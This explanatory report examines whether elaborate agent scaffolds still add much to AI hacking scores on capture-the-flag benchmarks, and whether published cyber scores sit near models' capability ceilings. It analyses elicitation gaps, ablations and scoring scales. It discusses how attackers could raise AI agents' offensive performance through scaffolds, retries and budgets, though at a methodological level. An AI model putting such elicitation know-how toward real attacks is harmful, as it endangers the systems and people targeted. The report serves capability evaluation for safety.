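# Do scaffold gains shrink as AI models get stronger, and are published cyber scores near the ceiling?

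## Scaffolds, capture-the-flag scores and the ceiling question

A large language model by itself only turns text into more text. To do anything on a computer, including hacking, it needs software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and keeps a record of the run. Researchers call this software a scaffold or, often, a harness, and they call a model working inside one an agent. A hacking test for AI agents therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can score quite differently when the scaffold changes.

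How much the scaffold still matters is in dispute. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of a popular set of hacking puzzles with a simple scaffold, where an elaborate one had managed 72% on the full set. Some later studies report that elaborate scaffolds add less when the model is stronger. Even if simple agents now match elaborate ones, a published hacking score may be well below the most that the model can do, because any comparison covers only the scaffolds that somebody has built and tested.

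### Capture-the-flag tasks

Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text called the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to the 1993 DEFCON hacking conference. AI benchmarks mostly borrow from "jeopardy" contests, which consist of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). In some other contests, teams attack each other's machines while defending their own.

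Testers like CTFs because a program can score them. It compares the submitted string with the right answer and records a 1 or a 0, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. However, an agent that got nine tenths of the way scores the same as one that did nothing. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) therefore breaks its tasks into subtasks, each with its own question and answer, to allow partial credit. Published headline scores usually give only the share of whole tasks solved.

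A CTF task can be as small as this invented example at high-school level. Players get the prompt "Can you read my note?" and a text file containing one line, synt{uryyb_jbeyq}. Each letter has been shifted thirteen places along the alphabet. Shifting by thirteen again gives flag{hello_world}, and submitting that string solves the task.

### The plain agent

An agent with a minimal scaffold would probably need three turns. The scaffold starts by sending the model the task statement and the file name. In the first turn, the model writes a thought, that it should look at the file first, and a command to print the contents. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated container and adds the output to the model's next input. In the second turn, the model writes a thought that the line already has the braces and underscore of a flag, so only the letters have changed, which suggests a shifted alphabet.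 It then writes a command to shift them back, and the output contains the readable flag. In the third turn, the model writes a thought identifying the flag as the answer and submits it.

This is the ReAct loop, which *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced for question answering, text games and web shopping. The formal change is small. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, containing its observations and actions so far, and chooses an action from the set *A* that its environment accepts. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L*, called a thought, is added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and shapes what the model writes afterwards. It has no effect on the environment and returns no observation.

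A model can use its thoughts to split a goal into parts, track progress or revise a plan after a surprise. A plain agent leaves this planning to the model. One reason to expect scaffolds to matter less over time is that a stronger model may do in its thoughts what a weaker one did only with outside software.

A known weakness of the loop is that agents can get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of failures on a set of Wikipedia questions and classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes this repetition. Their model dates from 2022 and current ones are far better, but a more elaborate scaffold might still keep an agent from getting stuck on an unpromising line of attack.

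### What elaborate scaffolds add

The smallest addition is a separate planning step. In one design by Turtayev and colleagues, the scaffold lists the available files, has the model write a plan, and then carries it out turn by turn, planning again before the sixth turn. In another design, a stronger model writes the plan and a cheaper one does the rest. Multi-agent scaffolds divide the work further, with one copy of a model assigning subtasks to other copies, each with its own history.

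Retrieval lets an agent search the web or a stored collection of notes while it works. Special tools let it do more in a single action. For example, the framework of Shao and colleagues has a function that decompiles a program, turning machine code back into something like source code. EnIGMA, the elaborate scaffold behind the 72% result, gave the model interactive tools that a simple one-command-at-a-time interface does not support.

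Search over alternative actions is the most expensive of these ideas. Turtayev and colleagues tried a version of a method known as Tree of Thoughts:

1. The model proposes five candidate commands.
2. For each candidate, the scaffold resets the environment, replays every earlier command and then runs the new one.
3. An evaluator compares the five outcomes and puts the best two in a queue, each with its history.
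4. The agent continues from the next history in the queue. If the queue grows beyond five entries, only the best two survive.

This would make little sense for the scrambled note, since most of the branches would decode the same line in the same way. On a long task with many dead ends, backing out of a bad choice could be worth the replays.

Some scaffold changes don't need this kind of engineering. The original scaffold for the puzzles that Turtayev and colleagues studied allowed ten commands, showed the model only its last five exchanges and cut each output to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues showed the model the whole history, raised the output limit to 3,500 characters, allowed more turns, preinstalled software that the model had tried to use and made it answer in a fixed format. Like rewording a prompt or letting the agent try again, these changes take little effort, and any competent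 attacker would make them.

Scaffold changes don't divide neatly into those that take little work and those that take a lot. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two weeks of concentrated work that changed the prompts, the command-line tool and the agent's design all at once. A study that finds "the scaffold" made no difference may have varied only one of these. A plain agent is also a stronger baseline if it has the right software installed.

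The scaffold gain is the change in a model's score when a simpler scaffold is replaced with a more elaborate one. The scaffold spread is the gap between the best and worst scores the same model gets across all the scaffolds tested. The spread can be large even when the gain is zero or negative, for example when the more elaborate scaffold scores worst.

### Attempts, budgets and the ceiling

Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten, but if *p* is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts it makes.

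With the original scaffold, Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten, while GPT-4o went from 26 to 43. These large gains required no engineering, and they make it risky to compare scores across publications. Shao and colleagues count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, while AISI generally averages over ten repeats, which estimates pass@1. The measure that better reflects the real threat depends on the attack. An attacker can retry with little penalty on an unwatched machine, but a defender who notices the first failure may stop the attack entirely.

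The other basic limit is the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) an agent may read and write in one attempt. Testers also cap the number of turns or the running time. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 turns in their main runs and kept only the last three exchanges in the agent's memory. AISI has used budgets of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Runs that long can overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to summarise or trim the history. This step is called compaction, and if done poorly it can lose information the agent needs to solve the task.

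The ceiling is the best score a model could reach under any feasible scaffold and budget, without further training. Testers don't observe the ceiling directly. They measure a score, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what the same model could score with better scaffolds, prompts or budgets. Past gaps have been very large. Turtayev and colleagues note that Google's Project Zero security team used a better agent design to raise scores on one class of memory bugs in a Meta benchmark from 5% to 100%, and on a harder class from 24% to 76%.

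### The main benchmarks

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. The tasks are easy. Zhang and colleagues note that InterCode-CTF's authors solved them in an average of three and a half minutes each.

NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks from the qualifying and final rounds of a university-level contest. The tasks' creators assigned each one between 1 and 500 points based on how difficult they judged it to be. Shao and colleagues first tried five models on the benchmark. Two solved no tasks, and the other three solved at most one in eight in any category.

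Cybench draws 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. It measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

That picture is long out of date. *Section 3*, a page of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that both that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% at pass@1 on Cybench, with Mythos Preview tested on 35 of the 40 tasks. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that too few unsolved tasks remain to measure further improvement. Saturation also makes scaffolds hard to compare, because two agents that solve nearly every task will score about the same whatever their differences.

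Testers have been moving to harder material. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no CTF benchmark among its cyber capability tests and uses tasks such as building working exploits for known flaws in real software. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain several steps across machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for environments with active defenders.

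### What depends on the answer

Developers and governments use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic sorts its models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, said it was getting closer to Tier 2, and cited its test performance as the reason for extra safeguards on the general release. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

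A tester who overlooks a large elicitation gap may clear a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests. Assuming a gap that does not exist can lead to unnecessary safeguards, which get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that its filters block some benign uses.

An attacker may use a different scaffold from the tester's. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of browser exploitation, Anthropic used the uniform scaffold supplied by the benchmark's creators rather than one native to its own model. This makes sense for comparing models, but it does not show how well an attacker could do with a scaffold tailored to one model and one target. Outsiders do make that kind of effort. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. But Armadin also used additional training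 and human expertise, so the result does not isolate what a scaffold can do for a fixed model.

The argument that current scores are close to the ceiling starts with how well plain agents have done. If a simple loop with sensible tools does as well as designs that took far more work, the extra machinery was probably supplying something the model already had. There is a parallel in software engineering, where AISI found that the best outside scaffolds beat a simple ReAct agent by a wide margin in late 2024, but its most recent tests show signs that the two are converging. On this view, a competent tester who makes the easy changes and allows a generous budget has missed little of what the model can do.

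But AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving its scaffold. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed. AISI says it may be underestimating the ceiling, since it does not maximise computing power at test time or always build bespoke scaffolds. It also cautions that its convergence result could reflect a saturated benchmark, or a delay before anyone builds good scaffolds for new models.

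Even the plain-agent result can be read in more than one way. Turtayev and colleagues took it to mean that a little engineering can bring out a model's abilities and that earlier testers had badly underestimated those abilities, but they still described the models as "underelicited". A simple agent that ties with an elaborate one may have reached the model's limit, or the elaborate scaffold may not have been very good.

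## What a shrinking scaffold gain can and cannot show

A tie between a simple scaffold and an elaborate one would be good evidence of a ceiling if nobody could build anything better than those two. Some notation makes the gap in that argument easier to see. Write S(*m*, *c*, *b*) for the score of model *m* with scaffold *c* and budget *b*, where the budget covers tokens, turns and attempts. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, use a similar expression with the scorer as its third term. The ceiling is then

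C(*m*) = max S(*m*, *c*, *b*), taken over all feasible scaffolds *c* and budgets *b*,

and the elicitation gap of a particular test is C(*m*) − S(*m*, *c*, *b*).

The ceiling depends on what counts as "feasible", and for whom. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that testers aim for the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is always another way to improve a score, so there is no clear place to stop. The ceiling can also rise after a model's release, when somebody invents a better scaffold, even though the model hasn't changed.

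### Two tested scaffolds and the maximum

Apart from the luck of individual runs, each test score is a lower bound on the ceiling, which is the model's score with the best scaffold. If a plain agent scores 50% and an elaborate one scores 52%, the ceiling is at least 52%, but the results fit a ceiling of 53% and a ceiling of 100% equally well. The two-point gain therefore doesn't show that either scaffold is close to the best one.

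This has happened in practice. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used strong "builder" models to write scaffolds that helped a weaker "target" model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. With scaffolds from two of the builders, the target averaged 67.5% and 68.1%. A tester with only those two scaffolds would have seen a gap of 0.6 points and might have concluded that scaffolds no longer mattered. But with a scaffold designed by human researchers, the same target scored 93.9%.

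Command-line agents show a similar pattern. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to improve a scaffold for GPT-5.3-Codex. The improved scaffold scored 80.6%, compared with 72.2% for the best existing scaffold tested, Codex, which OpenAI built for this kind of work. The test had only 18 tasks, so the improvement comes to about one and a half tasks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) also reports an automatic search that beat a hand-engineered scaffold, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and by November *HarnessFlow* (2026) had beaten Meta-Harness by an average of 3.95 points on six benchmarks. Some of these margins may be inflated. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites work that found limited gains on held-out tasks and warned that results look too good when the search and the test share tasks. Still, the best scaffold at the time of a comparison has often been beaten soon afterwards.

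A small gap on a single attempt can also widen when agents get more attempts. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, the four leading agents scored within three points of each other on a single attempt but ranged from 72.8% to 79.2% with four. Those agents used different models, but two scaffolds around one model could diverge in the same way if one produced more varied attempts.

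Inferring a ceiling from a tie would be justified if each addition to a scaffold helped less than the one before, because a small gain from one step up would then imply small gains from later steps. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises with scaffold complexity in this way, along a roughly concave curve. But the study presents the curve as a hypothesis to test, and scaffolds differ in more than complexity. Adding a missing decompiler makes a scaffold only slightly more complex, yet it could make a whole category of reverse-engineering tasks solvable at once.

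### Why a gain might shrink

Some reports compare several models and find that the scaffold gain, S(*m*, elaborate, *b*) − S(*m*, plain, *b*), is smaller for stronger models. At least three different things could produce this pattern, so the point where the extrapolated gain reaches zero is not necessarily the ceiling.

A stronger model may do things for itself, such as planning, that the scaffold used to supply. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) preregistered the prediction that frontier models would show smaller performance gaps between scaffolds than mid-tier models, because elicitation matters less for a more capable model.

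Alternatively, the benchmark may be close to saturated. If the plain agent already solves 97%, no scaffold can add more than three points.

The scaffolds may also share a limitation, such as a low budget or a missing tool. For example, if both stop after 30 turns, the elaborate scaffold can still help a weaker model by catching some of its many early mistakes. A stronger model makes few such mistakes and fails mainly on tasks that need 100 turns, so the elaborate scaffold helps it less. The gain shrinks even though the stronger model could do much better with a higher turn limit.

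These explanations predict different results if the tester changes the conditions:

| Why the gain shrank | Same scaffolds, harder tasks | Same tasks, higher budget and more tools for both scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| The model does the scaffold's work itself | The gain stays small | The gain stays small, though both scores may rise |
| Few unsolved tasks remain | The gain comes back | Little changes, since both scores are already near 100% |
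| The scaffolds share a limitation | The gain stays small | Both scores rise, and the gain may come back |

Even the first explanation applies only to functions that the elaborate scaffold had. A model that plans well without a planner may still benefit from a tool it wasn't given.

Run logs can help with the third. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, reports that in 93% of one set of unsolved runs the agent submitted a patch that failed the tests, while the time limit stopped only 0.4%. More time would probably have helped few of those runs. A missing tool is harder to spot in the logs, because an agent without it may just submit a wrong answer. The direct way to check a budget is to raise it and see whether the score improves.

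A scaffold gain can shrink for more than one reason at once. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a data-collection benchmark whose standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the result. On one task, all seven models scored a perfect 1.000 with this scaffold. When the models had to do this work themselves, the four strongest still scored 1.000, GPT-4o fell to 0.400, and the two weakest fell to zero. The scaffold gain was therefore 1.0 for the two weakest models and zero for the four strongest. The strongest models had taken over the scaffold's work, but they also already had the maximum score, so this task can't show whether a better scaffold would have helped them on harder tasks.

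### The arithmetic of headroom

One way to allow for headroom is to compare odds, the number of tasks solved for each one unsolved, instead of percentages. A rise from 50% to 70% takes the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, which multiplies them by 7/3. At 90%, the odds are 9:1, and multiplying them by 7/3 gives 21:1, or about 95.5%. The 20-point gain from 50% and the gain of about 5.5 points from 90% are therefore equal in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), at ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

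So a scaffold gain could fall by almost three quarters in points while the scaffold did exactly as much for the model on this scale. The results of Huang and colleagues on three benchmarks show how much the choice matters (the log-odds are calculated here from their scores):

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceAgent (financial analysis) | 60.0% | 76.7% | 16.7 | 0.79 |
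| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 | 0.47 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 90.0% | 96.7% | 6.7 | 1.18 |

The smallest gain in points is the largest in log-odds. This deserves little weight, because log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the scale. On a 30-task test, solving 29 tasks instead of 27 would produce the entire LiveCodeBench change.

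Log-odds also rest on a particular model of how scores arise. In its simplest form,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model ability + scaffold effect − task difficulty,

where *p* is the chance of solving a given task. This is known as a Rasch model, after a method for scoring exams. The scaffold effect is a constant, so it is the same for every model and every task. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, start from this form but add terms for particular combinations, such as a scaffold that suits one task or one model, because real scaffolds don't help uniformly.

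Applying log-odds to a total score has another problem, which is that it treats all the tasks in a benchmark as equally difficult. Suppose half the tasks have a 99% chance of success and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is 50%, as before, but raising the log-odds of every task by 0.85 now lifts it to only 50.9%, instead of 70%. Real benchmarks can look much like this. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the small model with its original scaffold failed the same 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Broken tasks are also a problem, because the log-odds scale assumes that a score of 100% is reachable.

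Another reasonable measure is the share of failures the scaffold removes. By that measure, the scaffold did more for the stronger model, because the rise from 50% to 70% removes 40% of failures and the rise from 90% to 95.5% removes about 55%. Whether a gain shrinks can therefore depend on the scale, and no scale is neutral. If a gain shrinks in points but not in log-odds, limited headroom could explain it, and the claim that the stronger model has absorbed the scaffold's skill needs other evidence.

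### A direct comparison of weaker and stronger targets

Qian and colleagues provide some of that evidence by having the same builders write scaffolds for two target models. Each builder saw a labelled sample of 5% of the questions and could revise its scaffold repeatedly before the scaffold was tested on 3,900 items from four benchmarks. The targets' weights never changed. The study has 72 runs in total, and five builders worked on both targets, three times each.

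GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker target, rose from 48.8% to 75.0% on average, a gain of 26.2 points. Gemini-3.5-flash rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, a gain of 11.0 points. The direction was the same for all five builders. The weaker target's gain was 2.4 times as large in points, but only about 1.5 times as large in log-odds (roughly 1.15 against 0.75). The scaffolds removed 51% of the weaker target's errors and 46% of the stronger one's. The stronger target had less room to improve, which accounts for much of the difference in gains, and for nearly all of it when gains are measured as the share of errors removed.

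Results on the separate benchmarks support the same conclusion. On BigToM, both targets started at about 50%, roughly what guessing would give on its two-choice questions. The weaker target gained 39 points and the stronger one gained 42. Scaffolds tended to hurt the stronger target where it was already good. Its average fell from 82% to 77% on one benchmark and from 98% to 96% on another. The stronger target scored below its baseline in 9 of 20 builder–benchmark pairs, and the weaker target never did.

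Qian and colleagues call this a headroom law. They report a correlation of 0.75 between headroom, which is 100% minus the baseline score, and the gain, which is the new score minus the baseline. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because a lower baseline raises both quantities. Headroom and gain would be correlated even if final scores were unrelated to baselines.

The human-designed scaffold gives better evidence about ceilings. It raised the weaker target's score to 93.9% and the stronger target's to 94.1%. The stronger target gained less, 18 points against 45, because both ended at nearly the same score. The builders' scaffolds had raised the stronger target's score by an average of 11 points. The human-designed scaffold added another 7, so the 11-point gain did not show that the target had reached its limit.

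These were multiple-choice questions, with only two target models, and some scaffolds answered most of them with ordinary code, hardly using the target model, so their scores reflect the scaffold more than the model. Hacking tasks may allow fewer such shortcuts. Gains also don't always track the baseline score. When Huang and colleagues moved their command-line scaffold to other models, GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50.0%, but one gained 23.3 points and the other 3.8. Some of that difference is surely noise, since there were only 18 tasks.

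### Equal totals, different tasks

A total score also doesn't show which tasks the model solved. Suppose scaffold A solves 50 of 100 tasks and scaffold B also solves 50, with 30 in common. The scaffold gain is zero, but together they solve 50 + 50 − 30 = 70 tasks. A larger scaffold that runs A and then B could therefore score 70%, though it would need a bigger budget. This is easy to do with CTFs because the checker rejects wrong flags. On tasks without such a check, somebody would have to know which scaffold's answer to trust.

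*ReCreate* (2026) describes five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, that tried the same 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147, and the five together solved 184. Only 52 issues were solved by all five. *ReCreate* treats the best scaffold's failure on the 37 issues that only other scaffolds solved as a weakness of scaffold design, since the model was the same.

But a second run of the same scaffold would also have solved some new issues. In the example with A and B, suppose scaffold A has a 72% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 28% chance of solving each of the other 50. Two runs of A would each solve about 50 tasks, with about 30 in common, so together they would solve about 70. Rerunning A would therefore add about as many solved tasks as running B.

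Rerunning the same agent can substantially raise the share of problems solved at least once. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one model three times with one scaffold on business-planning problems, and that share was 15 to 19 points above the average single run. *ReCreate*'s five scaffolds together beat the best one by 12 points, but there were no reruns for comparison. The benchmarks and models differ, so this doesn't show that luck explains the 12 points, but it easily could. *Contain, Conform, Compare* allows for luck in its own results. Two modified agents solved 7 of the 83 tasks that the original had never solved, but the paper doesn't credit the modifications, because a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs.

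*Harness-S* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence of real differences between scaffolds. On 149 tasks, nine scaffolds each repaired between 11 and 15 of a base scaffold's failures, and together they repaired 29. The model always chose its most probable next word, which should reduce the role of luck. The proper control is still to give one scaffold as many runs as all nine get together, as at least one study of scaffold swaps has done.

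Hardy and colleagues avoid part of the problem by pooling many models. They analysed 22 benchmarks, and their main dataset covers nine of them, with 29,923 runs by 54 models (counting each reasoning setting of a model separately) and 13 scaffolds. They split the log-odds of success into parts for the task, the model, the scaffold and their combinations. The task–scaffold part measures whether a scaffold helps on a particular task across the models that tried it. Each task–scaffold combination has about 12 runs on average, so a single lucky run has limited effect on the estimate.

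The task-specific part of the scaffold effect has a standard deviation of 1.03, and an increase of that size would raise a task's chance of success from 50% to about 74%. The overall scaffold effect, which would raise or lower the total score, has an estimated standard deviation of 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 1.74. The data are therefore compatible with scaffolds that have similar total scores but differ a good deal in which tasks they solve. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger between scaffolds than between models.

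If scaffold gains shrink with model strength for reasons other than headroom, that should appear in the model–scaffold part of the variation. This part has a smaller standard deviation, 0.36, with another 0.55 for effects specific to one benchmark. But the analysis doesn't sort models by strength, so this variation need not mean that stronger models gain less. The coverage is also limited. Each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three scaffolds, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, and none of the benchmarks tests hacking.

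## Component tests on capture-the-flag benchmarks

Much of the early evidence about scaffolds on hacking tasks comes from component tests, in which researchers add or remove one part of an agent and count how many tasks it solves. The study behind the 95% result, by Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, is one of these. It dates from December 2024 and its models are now several generations old, so its scores don't reflect what current models can do. Its comparison of 95% with EnIGMA's 72% still needs scrutiny, because it is a large part of the case that plain agents match elaborate ones.

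### Early scores on InterCode-CTF

The first scores were low. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to ten turns per task. It solved 40 of 100 tasks, each within the first four turns. When its first approach failed, GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small changes, so more turns alone would probably not have helped much.

In early 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, which its evaluators took as a sign of weak hacking ability. That September, EnIGMA solved 72 of 100, and its developers credited the interactive tools they had built for it. Turtayev and colleagues report both figures and list the tasks that DeepMind left out. Excluding the tasks on their list would leave 78, not 81, so the task totals are a little uncertain.

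### From 26 tasks to 81

Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a recorded answer that no longer matched a website. On the other 85, with the original scaffold and one attempt per task, o1-preview solved 49 and GPT-4o solved 26.

The team then read its logs and made low-effort fixes, such as showing the model its whole history and using OpenAI's "structured output" feature to keep its replies in a set format. Agents had often found a flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so the team raised the limit from ten turns to twelve. It also moved the agents to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work.

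After these repairs, the team compared ways of prompting the model. A version that planned before acting beat the original scaffold, and ReAct beat both. The final agent, ReAct&Plan, used GPT-4o for thoughts and actions over 30 turns and had o1-preview write a plan before the twelfth turn.

| Agent, with GPT-4o acting | Attempts per task | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 1 | 26 |
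| Original scaffold | up to 10 | 43 |
| ReAct, 10 turns | not stated | about 71 |
| ReAct, 30 turns | up to 5 | 78 |
| ReAct&Plan, 30 turns | up to 5 | 81 |

The team built Tree of Thoughts for the tasks that were still unsolved, but it did no better than ReAct&Plan. Retrying with ReAct worked better.

Most of the improvement came from simple changes. The final agent solved 71 tasks with GPT-4o-mini taking the actions, while o1-preview had solved 49 in the original scaffold. The comparison favors GPT-4o-mini, which had five attempts and a plan from o1-preview. Still, a tester who used only the original scaffold would have underestimated what these models could do.

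Turtayev and colleagues still considered the models "underelicited" after their agent reached 95%, noting that it solved many tasks in one or two turns without complex engineering. Only four tasks remained unsolved, so a better scaffold could not have raised the score much.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found similar room for improvement in a different model. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, initially solved an average of 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in a single attempt. With eight GPU-hours, costing under $36, they raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, which puts it above 80%. The most effective method was to have the model read its failed attempt and rewrite its task instructions before trying again. This beat retrying with unchanged instructions, so even pass@k can understate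 what an attacker could achieve with several attempts.

### What the ablation can detect

To find out which parts of ReAct&Plan mattered, Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the final agent | Solved, of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
| No extra software packages | 78 | 3 |
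| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |

The three-task difference is well within the noise, so it doesn't support a ranking of the components. Both agents attempted the same 85 tasks, so the evidence comes from the tasks that only one of them solved. The evidence for the plan is strongest if there were exactly three such tasks and the planning agent solved them all. Even then, if the plan made no difference, either agent would be equally likely to solve each one, and the same agent would solve all three a quarter of the time. If there were seven such tasks and the planning agent solved five, the evidence would be weaker still.

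Treating the scores as independent samples gives a similar answer. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.953 × 0.047/85 + 0.918 × 0.082/85) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points, while the difference itself is 3.5 points.

The two biggest losses are harder to attribute to chance. Eight differences that all go the same way would occur by chance one time in 128, and ten would occur one time in 512. The odds are less extreme if a few tasks also went the other way, but these effects are probably real. Neither supports elaborate scaffolding, because the eight tasks depended on a fixed reply format and the ten on a bigger model.

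The small differences are weak evidence for two further reasons. First, the team started from its best configuration, and the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated a little by luck, so the altered versions would tend to look slightly worse even if the alterations did nothing. Second, allowing five attempts makes real effects harder to see. If a component raises the chance of solving each task in one attempt from 50% to 70%, the chance of at least one success in five rises only from 96.9% to 99.8%, a difference of about two and a half tasks in 85.

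Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but their ablation can't confirm this because they never removed it. The losses from removing the plan, the extra turns, the packages, the longer time limit and the structured output add up to 21 tasks. Subtracting these from 81 leaves 60, still far above the 43 that GPT-4o solved in ten attempts with the original scaffold. The remaining gap of 17 may well come from ReAct's thoughts, the full history and the longer outputs, none of which the ablation tested, though components can also overlap or depend on each other.

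ReAct doesn't help on every task, either. In the original InterCode paper, Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare it with the "try again" strategy that Turtayev and colleagues later used as their baseline, on two other kinds of task. ReAct raised the success rate from 47.3% to 58.7% on database queries but lowered it from 46.5% to 20.5% on command-line tasks.

The Palisade study compares designs and provides little evidence about model generations. It reports results in the original scaffold for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but only GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini took the actions in the final agent. The study therefore doesn't provide scaffold gains for both a weaker and a stronger model, which would be needed to tell whether the gain was shrinking.

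### Did the plain agent match EnIGMA?

The 95% and the 72% come from different sets of tasks. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100, while Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks and tested on the other 85. EnIGMA's score on those 85 could be anywhere from 67% (57 tasks), if it solved all 15 dropped tasks, to 85% (72 tasks), if it solved none of them. Other agents did solve some of the dropped tasks. CTFAgent, the GPT-4-Turbo agent from *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), solved 30 of the benchmark's 33 general-skills tasks. Turtayev and colleagues kept only 29 of those 33, so CTFAgent must have solved at least one that they dropped.

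The Palisade agent also had up to five attempts, while Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA among the studies that did not use repeated attempts. It might be fairer to compare EnIGMA with the ten-turn ReAct agent, which solved about 71 of the 85 tasks. Turtayev and colleagues don't specify whether that agent had only one attempt at each task. If it did, its score was near the top of EnIGMA's possible range of 57 to 72.

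Turtayev and colleagues also don't name the model behind EnIGMA's score of 72, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model. Their own agent used o1-preview for planning, which was released in the same month as the EnIGMA paper. The choice of planner probably mattered little, since the agent solved 79 tasks with GPT-4o's plans and 81 with o1-preview's. But the 78 tasks it solved without a plan are the better figure for a plain agent, since an agent with a second, stronger model as its planner isn't really plain.

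Together, these results make it plausible that a well-equipped plain agent could do about as well as EnIGMA on high-school puzzles. They don't show that it would do better, or that interactive tools add nothing. Testing either claim would require running both scaffolds with the same model, tasks and number of attempts.

The ranking of two scaffolds can change when both are run with the same models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares EnIGMA's published score of 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench with 19.0% for D-CIPHER, a multi-agent scaffold, and credits the difference to D-CIPHER's division of work among three agents. But when Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran both scaffolds with the same three models on 180 of the benchmark's tasks, EnIGMA scored higher with every model. Each agent had three attempts per task and a budget of about $3 per attempt.

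| Model | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 14.4% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 12.8% | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.6% | 1.7 |

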